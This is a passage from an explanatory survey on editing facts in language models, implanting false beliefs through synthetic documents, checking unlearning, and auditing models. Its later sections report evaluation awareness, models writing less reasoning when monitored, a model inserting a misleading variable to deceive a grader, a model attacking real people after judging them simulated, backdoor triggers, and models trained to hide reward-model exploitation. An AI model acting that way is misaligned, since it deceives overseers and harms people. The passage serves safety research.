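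In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend on the directions its weight matrices amplify most, and that repeated edits disrupt these directions. Protecting them helped in tests of up to 20,000 edits. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), small edits also have a large relative effect in directions where the normal signal is weak.

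Standard tests of edits can miss serious damage to the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in each of five pairings of model and editing method. Three fell to chance on MMLU, although they still produced every edited fact and appeared to leave unrelated facts alone.

Anand also measured how strongly models preferred their remembered answer to one in a passage. The cleanest case was Qwen2.5-7B after cautious training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen ones. Its MMLU score didn't change, but its preferences varied 36% less across facts the training hadn't targeted. In the most confident quarter of its decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The conflict tests described earlier may therefore need to be repeated after a model is edited, even if its benchmark scores haven't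 changed.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues argued that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers. Their evidence was that causal tracing had pointed to those layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and that edits also worked best there on average.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete and traced each one through the layers. Then they edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result as

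rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)

If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, layers with strong tracing effects should have high scores.

Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers that ROME doesn't normally edit, yet editing them at layer 6 worked.

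ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result with fine-tuning, with GPT-2 XL, and when they scored rephrased prompts and related subjects. They also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a prompt with noise added to the subject. The last of these closely imitates causal tracing. Even in the most favourable case, tracing explained only about three more percentage points of the variation.

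One explanation they offer is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a strong edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their other explanation is that tracing finds hidden states that carry a fact on one input, whereas editing finds places where changing the weights can alter the output.

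Later work supports both explanations. Makelov and colleagues found that ROME edits could work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original fact was. Researchers also use ROME without locating anything first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

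The best evidence for localization comes from finer methods that switch parts of a model off. The masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained and the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found show that localization can identify what to disable. Neither group used it to write in a new fact, so their results don't contradict Hase's.

It makes more sense to choose the layer for inserting facts by testing edits at several layers on a sample of facts than by tracing each fact separately. Removing a fact is a different problem, because the old information may remain elsewhere in the weights.

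### Training on documents about a world where the claim is true

ROME and its successors need a subject, a relation and a new answer. A claim such as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" doesn't fit this form well, because it would change a great deal else. Synthetic document fine-tuning avoids the problem by training the model on ordinary-looking text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a version based on a pipeline that Wang and colleagues published the same year:

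1. **Describe the world.** Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. For the gravity claim, the description should settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length.
2. **Generate varied documents.** Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then think of specific documents of each type, and then write them.
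3. **Criticize and revise.** Have the model criticize each document and then rewrite it.
4. **Mix and mark.** Add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, and don't train the model to predict the tag. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
5. **Train.** Fine-tune the model to predict the text, as in its original training.

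Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to implant one claim in Llama 3.3 70B, training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Training on varied documents carried over better to related questions than training on paraphrases of a description of the claim. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that models reason better with facts learned in training when the training data spells out the facts' consequences.

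The study also tested AlphaEdit on the same claims, after splitting each description into single-sentence edits. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. Training on documents usually implanted the claims more deeply, except when they blatantly contradicted basic knowledge.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Number of facts | Kind of claim | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
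| ROME | One or a few | One subject, one relation, one answer | About 4 seconds per fact for GPT-J on one GPU | Collapse after repeated edits |
| MEMIT | Up to 10,000 in one batch | Same | About 3 seconds per fact for GPT-J on one GPU | Changes to related subjects; collapse after many separate edits |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 to 3,000, in batches of 100 | Same | Slightly more than MEMIT | Failure on some architectures; decline by 5,000 edits |
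| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 10,000, one at a time | Same | As for MEMIT, plus a saved copy of the original model | Imprecise edits; weak on rephrased questions |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | One claim per training run in most tests | Several paragraphs, with consequences | Writing 40,000 documents and fine-tuning on 80,000 | Mentioning the claim where it doesn't belong |

For a single correction, such as a company's new chief executive, a calculated edit takes by far the least work of any change to the weights. Training on documents is worth the extra work when the model has to reason with the claim, for example when a researcher wants to study how a particular false belief affects a model's behavior.

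If new facts keep arriving, a developer can store them in a list and periodically apply the whole list to the original weights in one batch. At MEMIT's speed on GPT-J, 10,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours each time. The developer can withdraw a fact by deleting it from the list before the next run. Removing a fact is much harder once thousands of separate edits have accumulated in the same matrices.

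## Checking whether a change is deep and whether removed knowledge is gone

If a model answers "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is, it may have learned only a new answer to that question. Belief depth is how far a model treats an implanted claim like the rest of its knowledge in its reasoning, its responses to challenges, and its hidden states. After an attempt to remove a fact, a model that no longer answers "Seattle" may still have the fact in its weights.

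### Six checks on a moved landmark

Suppose a developer has edited a model's weights to change the Space Needle's location to Paris. This table lists checks of that edit, from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Example | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which city should I visit to go up the Space Needle? | The change depends on the wording |
| Other question formats | Is it true that the Space Needle is in Seattle? | The old fact survives in other formats |
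| Logical consequences | What currency do I need for a ticket to the Space Needle? | The model can repeat the claim but not combine it with other facts |
| Estimates several steps away | Roughly how much carbon dioxide would a school trip from London to the Space Needle produce? | The claim doesn't reach reasoning that never mentions the city |
| Challenge by the user | Are you sure? My guidebook says Seattle. | The model gives up the claim under pressure |
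| Internal readings | Does a probe for truth classify "The Space Needle is in Paris" as true? | The model may represent the claim differently from what it knows |

The second check matters because models may store a fact separately for different question formats. The fourth is hard because the model has to infer the city from the tower, then the distance and means of transport, and then the emissions, without any mention of Paris.

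Each check needs a control. A model that now places everything in Paris would pass the first three checks, so the tester should also ask about Pike Place Market, which the model should still place in Seattle. A model that changes its answer whenever a user disagrees would fail the fifth check even on true facts, so the tester should also challenge it about the Eiffel Tower.

The tester also has to decide what follows from the claim. Seattle built the Space Needle for its 1962 World's Fair. If the tower is in Paris, either the fair took place there or someone later moved the tower to France, and each story has different consequences. A one-sentence edit doesn't specify which story is true, whereas the longer descriptions used in synthetic document fine-tuning do.

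### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a systematic test of the third check. A ripple effect is a change in other facts that follows from an edit. If Rome moves to France, for example, the Colosseum changes country too. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests several kinds of effect:

- **Logic.** If the Space Needle is in Paris and Paris is in France, the Space Needle is in France.
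- **Facts about the new answer.** The mayor of the Space Needle's city is now the mayor of Paris.
- **Facts that lead to the subject.** The tower that the architect John Graham designed is now in Paris.
- **Other names.** The edit should also hold for other names of the same subject.
- **Facts that should survive.** The Space Needle is as tall as before.

The scores cover only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged only 38% to 66% on models of the time. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, but much less often to logical consequences, especially for famous subjects, which have more connected facts. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

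Of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits, it declined to answer 45%, gave the original answer to only 20.5%, and wrote something else wrong or irrelevant for the rest. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than any edit, and beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE*. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. Before any edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chains separately and answered 40.5% of the combined questions. After ROME edits, it could still recall all the facts needed for 84.6% of the chains, but it answered only 7.4% of the combined questions. If the new facts had been as easy to combine as the old ones, it should have answered about 34% (0.846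 × 40.5%). When the model wrote out its reasoning, it answered 39.5% before the edits and 19.9% after them. This fits the evidence from invented facts that models have trouble chaining newly learned facts unless they write out the steps.

Newer editing methods have not solved the problem shown in these 2023 results. *SUIT* (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 100 single edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. The edited model was always correct when a question used another name for the subject, but its accuracy was 21% on logical consequences of the edit, 48% on facts about the new answer and 0% on questions that identified the subject through another fact.

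Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report higher scores. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit got 60.5% of the logical consequences right, and their own method got 72.1%. But they had every method insert a set of related facts along with the main one, so these scores partly measure direct insertion. On GPT-J, five existing methods changed an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

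### "Believe It or Not"

Ripple tests show whether a model uses a new fact, but a model can use a claim that it would drop as soon as someone questioned it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., October 2025) tested use, robustness and internal representation together. It compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept a false claim: a system prompt (instructions at the start of the conversation), AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 versions of the system prompt, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one.

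The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To test generalization, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and they excluded ambiguous responses.

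In one robustness test, the model was told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, it had to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns.

To test internal representation, they trained a standard probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. They also used a stricter, adversarial probe to find any direction in the hidden states that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the probe's data. They then trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

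| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks and estimates | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps the claim under challenge | Often gives it up | Often gives it up | Usually, unless the claim is absurd |
| Standard probe classifies the claim as true | Usually | Less often | Usually, unless the claim is absurd |
| Adversarial probe can't tell the claim from a true one | No | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

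A system prompt therefore does well on half of these tests. It changes what the model does and makes a standard probe classify the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Only challenging the model or using the adversarial probe distinguishes this from a deep change. This helps explain why putting a fact in the prompt worked so well on RippleEdits, which didn't challenge the model's answers.

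More reasoning did not weaken the claims implanted through documents. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions, but it rarely switched positions partway through. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own firm beliefs, so a model trained to question them might behave differently. Larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

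### Claims that resist implanting

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how strongly they conflicted with the model's knowledge. The easiest were about events after its training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of emerging economies in January 2025. Next came invented versions of earlier events, then technical falsehoods such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The hardest claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

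The probability the model gave the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Plausible claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while absurd ones needed more and remained fragile. The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so a single test could have made the change look either deep or shallow.

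The adversarial probe missed every claim about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events, but detected the rest. Detecting a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe might respond to the style of the training documents. The researchers controlled for this with 20 true claims that the model had learned from the same kind of document, but the control was imperfect. They found that the probe partly measured how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

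The researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened the model's belief only in the absurd claims. It learned the others anyway, although it could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true did prevent it from believing the claim later.

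### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* by training one model to accept any claim in a marked field of its system prompt.

Each training example put a claim in this field, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. The model learned to predict only the document. The researchers included true claims so that the field would not become a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with the field empty or containing an irrelevant claim. They tested the model on claims it had not seen in training.

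The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on simple questions about unseen claims rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000, so each tenfold increase added about 0.1. These unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose, from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

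Most of the detailed comparisons used a model trained on 1,025 claims. On consequences and estimates, it performed almost as well as models trained separately on each claim, except on claims about events after its training data. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt more often. When challenged, it maintained the claims clearly less firmly than the separately trained models, but much more firmly than the original model. In a test where a user objected twice, the model trained on 1,025 claims maintained the false claim to the end in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

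The method did have one advantage over separate training, as it left the model less likely to call invented things real. The researchers asked the models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. This rose to 34.3% in models trained on a single false claim, but only to 11.6% in the model that learned to believe its prompt. Checks on an implanted claim should therefore also test whether the model has become worse at telling real things from invented ones.

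### The lens reading and a warning

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states into words, to check for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. At each token, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". In the middle layers, at the end of the marked field, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged almost the same for both, with 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones.

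Training also reduced the signs of falsehood for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 words to between 0.31 and 0.34, which weakens this interpretation. The model may have become less likely to represent falsehood in a form the lens can read, without fully accepting the claims. The lens readings also did not predict which claims the trained model would keep when challenged.

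In a second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the claim without mentioning its source. As a result, the model held on to the claim in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. After this stage, the model was more likely to abandon claims with higher falsehood readings when challenged, which is some evidence that the lens measured something relevant.

But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so the model could have raised its score by learning not to mention the prompt. In one failed run, the model almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief depth makes that measure harder to trust. Partly for this reason, they tested the model on other kinds of question and used the lens, but a model that learns to hide its source on one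 kind of question may also hide it on others.

### Must the prompt and the weights differ in kind?

A model usually treats a claim in its prompt as reported information and a fact from its weights as background knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that this difference is at least partly a learned behavior. Their model often presented a new claim as background knowledge and added made-up supporting details, although the claim was only in the prompt. Training had changed how the weights process that part of the prompt.

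The claim still differs from one the model learned through training. It has no effect when it isn't in the prompt, and the model gives it up more easily. The habit may also be harder to change in larger models. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the unseen claims, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the field.

The experiment also shows that a model can keep repeating a false claim when challenged while the true fact is still in its weights, so this persistence is not evidence that the fact is gone. When the field was empty, the 8-billion-weight model was no more likely to produce the false claims than before training.

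### Blocked recall or erased storage

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Developers may want this for private information, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. A method can do this by erasing the information from the weights, or by leaving it there and preventing it from affecting the model's answers.

A refusal or a wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or still stores it. For example, three models might all fail to say where the Space Needle is. The first was never trained on text about the tower and guesses "Paris". The second stores "Seattle" but has learned to refuse questions about the tower. The third also stores "Seattle", but an edit makes it answer "Paris". The first and third give the same wrong answer, although only the first lacks the fact. The second model's refusal is also inconclusive, because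 a model can learn to refuse with or without the fact.

ROME and MEMIT edits seem to produce models of the third kind. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that edits to many different facts depend on a small shared part of the edited weights. When they disabled this part in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the models again preferred the original answer for 68% to 82% of edits they had not used to find it. The original answers must therefore have come from the models themselves. They conclude that the edits make later layers pay too much attention to the new signal, which suppresses the old fact. This may also help explain why edits spread so poorly to related facts.

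The strictest standard for removal is exact unlearning, which produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. One way to guarantee this is to split the training data into parts and save intermediate versions of the model, so that developers have to repeat only some of the training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this as too resource-intensive for large language models. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which allow some difference from the retrained model, and then have to check what remains.

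### Looking for what remains

Probes often find information that the model no longer expresses. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) report that a linear probe could still read information about supposedly forgotten data from hidden states. They also measured the information shared by the versions of a model before and after unlearning. Models with more shared information tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) similarly found that most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested on image classifiers left the information in the intermediate layers.

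A relearning test trains the model a little more and measures how quickly the missing knowledge returns. The result is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a clean model, which never saw the data. Suppose brief training raises the clean model's accuracy from 25% to 40% and the unlearned model's from 25% to 85%. The extra 45 points suggest that the unlearned model had kept something, though possibly only related knowledge that sped up learning. The two models should therefore be as similar as possible in other respects.

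According to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), supposedly erased knowledge can return even after further training on other data, because the network tends to go back to its original way of encoding it. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose could therefore restore the knowledge by accident, and should repeat the checks afterwards.

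*Compared to What?* (November 2026) evaluated these tests on language models that the researchers had built so that they knew whether the information was present, absent or suppressed. It compared the models at points where their ordinary behaviour was similar. Probes, the logit lens and relearning could all distinguish suppressed models from clean ones. Given one suppressed and one clean model picked at random, these measures ranked the two correctly between 65% and 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

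However, when the researchers applied the same measures to real unlearning methods, they got conflicting results about which methods had removed the information. Each measure may detect a different kind of trace. For example, a model can relearn information quickly even when that information never reaches the hidden states that a probe reads. A clear difference from a clean model on any one measure is therefore a reason to doubt that a fact is gone, but finding no difference on one measure is only weak evidence that it is. The researchers also found two silent bugs in their earlier code that had changed every behavioural result, so even the simplest scores need checking.

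### Leaving the data out

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by filtering the training data before training. If the filter catches every relevant document, the result is the clean model that unlearning is meant to approximate, with no stored fact to block or recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. Such models need these safeguards most because anyone can train them further.

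Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists or with a deletion request that arrives later. A filter can also miss documents, and a model may be able to infer a missing fact from others it learned, so developers still need to test the finished model. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt.

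## Auditing a model for what it knows, assumes and conceals

An auditor investigates what a model knows, assumes, aims at or conceals, and where to look depends on the question. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers. If the model has mistaken a customer for an employee, its hidden states during that conversation may show the mistake. If the model would reveal account details to anyone who typed a certain password, that behavior depends on its weights, and ordinary conversations may give no sign of it. To find out whether last month's training introduced this behavior, the bank could compare the model with the version from before that training.

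| Question | Evidence | Tools | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model take its present situation to be? | Hidden states on this input | Probes, the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders | Assumptions that nobody probes for; false details in descriptions |
| What could it do or say on other inputs? | The weights, or answers to a great many inputs | Parameter decomposition; varied prompts | Models too large to decompose; rare triggers |
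| What did training change? | Differences between two versions of the model | Comparing their hidden states or answers; searching the training data | Anything that both versions share |

### Reading whole statements from hidden states

A standard probe tests for one fact that a researcher chose in advance, such as whether the chest is empty. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, combined several probes to extract complete statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse". They used Tulu-2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

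Their first set of probes detects names and attributes. Each country, for example, has a vector u, which is the average hidden state for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token with hidden state h, the probe outputs the country with the largest u · h, or no country if every value is below a threshold.

The probes also have to work out which attribute belongs to which person, so Feng and colleagues looked for the directions that carry the binding labels. They erased the difference between the two people's labels, which should leave the model guessing, with a 50% chance of the right answer. Then they calculated which small change x at a name and small change y at an attribute would together restore the link:

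H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

F is the average probability of the right answer. The 50 strongest directions in H, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to swap two people's attributes. If the hidden state at "nurse" is more similar to the one at "Greg" than to the one at "Laura" along these directions, the method reports that Greg is the nurse.

The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The statements the probes recovered overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the model's own answers did, although in Spanish the probes got a whole text right less often.

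Feng and colleagues then made the model answer wrongly to see whether the probes still matched the text. In one test, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they trained the model to have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, so that it gave wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes remained accurate in both cases. In a third test, the text stated people's genders, but the model's answers leaned towards gender stereotypes about their jobs. The probes showed the same bias much less strongly, so the bias seems to have affected both how the model linked people to genders and how it used those links to answer.

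A model can therefore represent a text correctly and still answer questions about it wrongly. But these texts stated every fact outright, so the model only had to link the right words. The method was also noisy for texts with more than two people. Feng and colleagues recommend using the probes as evidence that an answer is unfaithful to the text, but warn against using them to certify that a model is faithful.

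Auditors also need to find assumptions that nobody anticipated. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that earlier probes of stories and board games couldn't do this, and describes Feng's method as a partial improvement because it builds statements from separate parts. Natural language autoencoders don't need the list of possible parts that Feng's method still requires.

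Probes for a model's own state can also succeed by matching words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every text and so can't represent a model's state. These embeddings passed the controls that several studies had used to rule out word matching, including tests on texts that never name the state.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

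Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters to auditors because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test and then behave differently in real use.

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. The model learns that Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder described one of Claude's hidden states with the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

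Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure evaluation awareness. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

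Nobody can compare these readings with what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the readings in the right direction on all six evaluations tested. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

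These percentages are more useful for comparing tests than as absolute rates. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed in its own text, and even descriptions of tokens right next to a statement of awareness didn't mention a test. Some descriptions mentioned only that a task had the format of SWE-bench, which a model can recognise without changing its behaviour.

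Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description captured something that affected the model's choices. They told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the edit into a change to the hidden state at one token. This produced odd numbers more often than a random change did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

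Descriptions can also suggest that a model is concealing something. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned doing so.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. References to deception appeared only at the final answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features confirmed that the model's earlier result had influenced the answer more than the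 calculator's result had.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers often use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests new models before release. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

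Some models often consider that someone may be watching. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. If a model writes less or adapts its text to a reader, its hidden states become more important evidence.

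Anthropic now includes hidden states in its own audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether the model's awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness* gives an older figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview, but this counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The 43%, the 29% and AISI's 96% measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

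cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, or it might do more damage because it assumes that the damage isn't real.

The second possibility has already caused trouble. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an AISI security test from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's written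 reasoning or its answers to direct questions to find out what situation the model assumes when it acts.

### What random testing misses

Hidden states can show what a model assumes only on the inputs that someone has tried. The probes in Feng's experiment could expose the Spanish backdoor only when the model read Spanish. If a trigger appears in a proportion p of inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random inputs is

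P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How common the trigger is | 10,000 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.003% |

If 30,000 random tests reveal no hidden behavior, an auditor can be fairly confident that any trigger for it is rarer than one in 10,000 requests. But a model that answers a billion requests would still have a 63% chance of receiving a one-in-a-billion trigger at least once, and someone who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

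The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the bad behaviour whenever it occurs. If they notice it only half the time, the 95% in the table falls to 78%. More importantly, the test inputs have to resemble real ones. If the trigger is a sign of real use that no test contains, more testing won't help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misaligned behaviour that depends on the context may be harder to find than it expects.

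Reading the weights could in principle avoid this problem, because they encode the model's response to a trigger even when no one supplies the trigger. An auditor with a complete account of the weights could look for parts that react to an unusual condition, such as a particular password, and trace their effects to the output.

No current method can do this for a large model. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-weight model, and their method learns which parts matter by running the model on ordinary text. If that text doesn't contain the trigger, the method may miss the parts that respond to it. Unused connections between overlapping concepts would also give the auditor many false leads.

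Natural language autoencoders don't fill this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when other methods can detect it. Producing descriptions for every token also takes too much compute when a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before and after a round of training can give both versions the same text and subtract their hidden states at each token:

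difference = h(after) − h(before)

Both versions process the same words, so the difference comes from the training. Narrow training can leave a trace that shows up even on unrelated text. For instance, a model trained on thousands of documents about baking might shift slightly towards baking while processing text about football.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of this effect by Minder, Dumas and colleagues. An AI agent that could compare hidden states from before and after training identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. For some models trained on synthetic documents, simple tools could recover content from the training data.

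Comparing a model with an earlier version can't reveal a problem that the earlier version already had. Outsiders rarely have the earlier version of a commercial model, so the method is mainly useful to developers and people who study open models.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the first well-known game, in which three of the four human teams found the objective.

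Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors and a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. The target's training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models developers use to score answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. To win, the auditor had to discover that the target knew about the biases, not just notice its odd habits.

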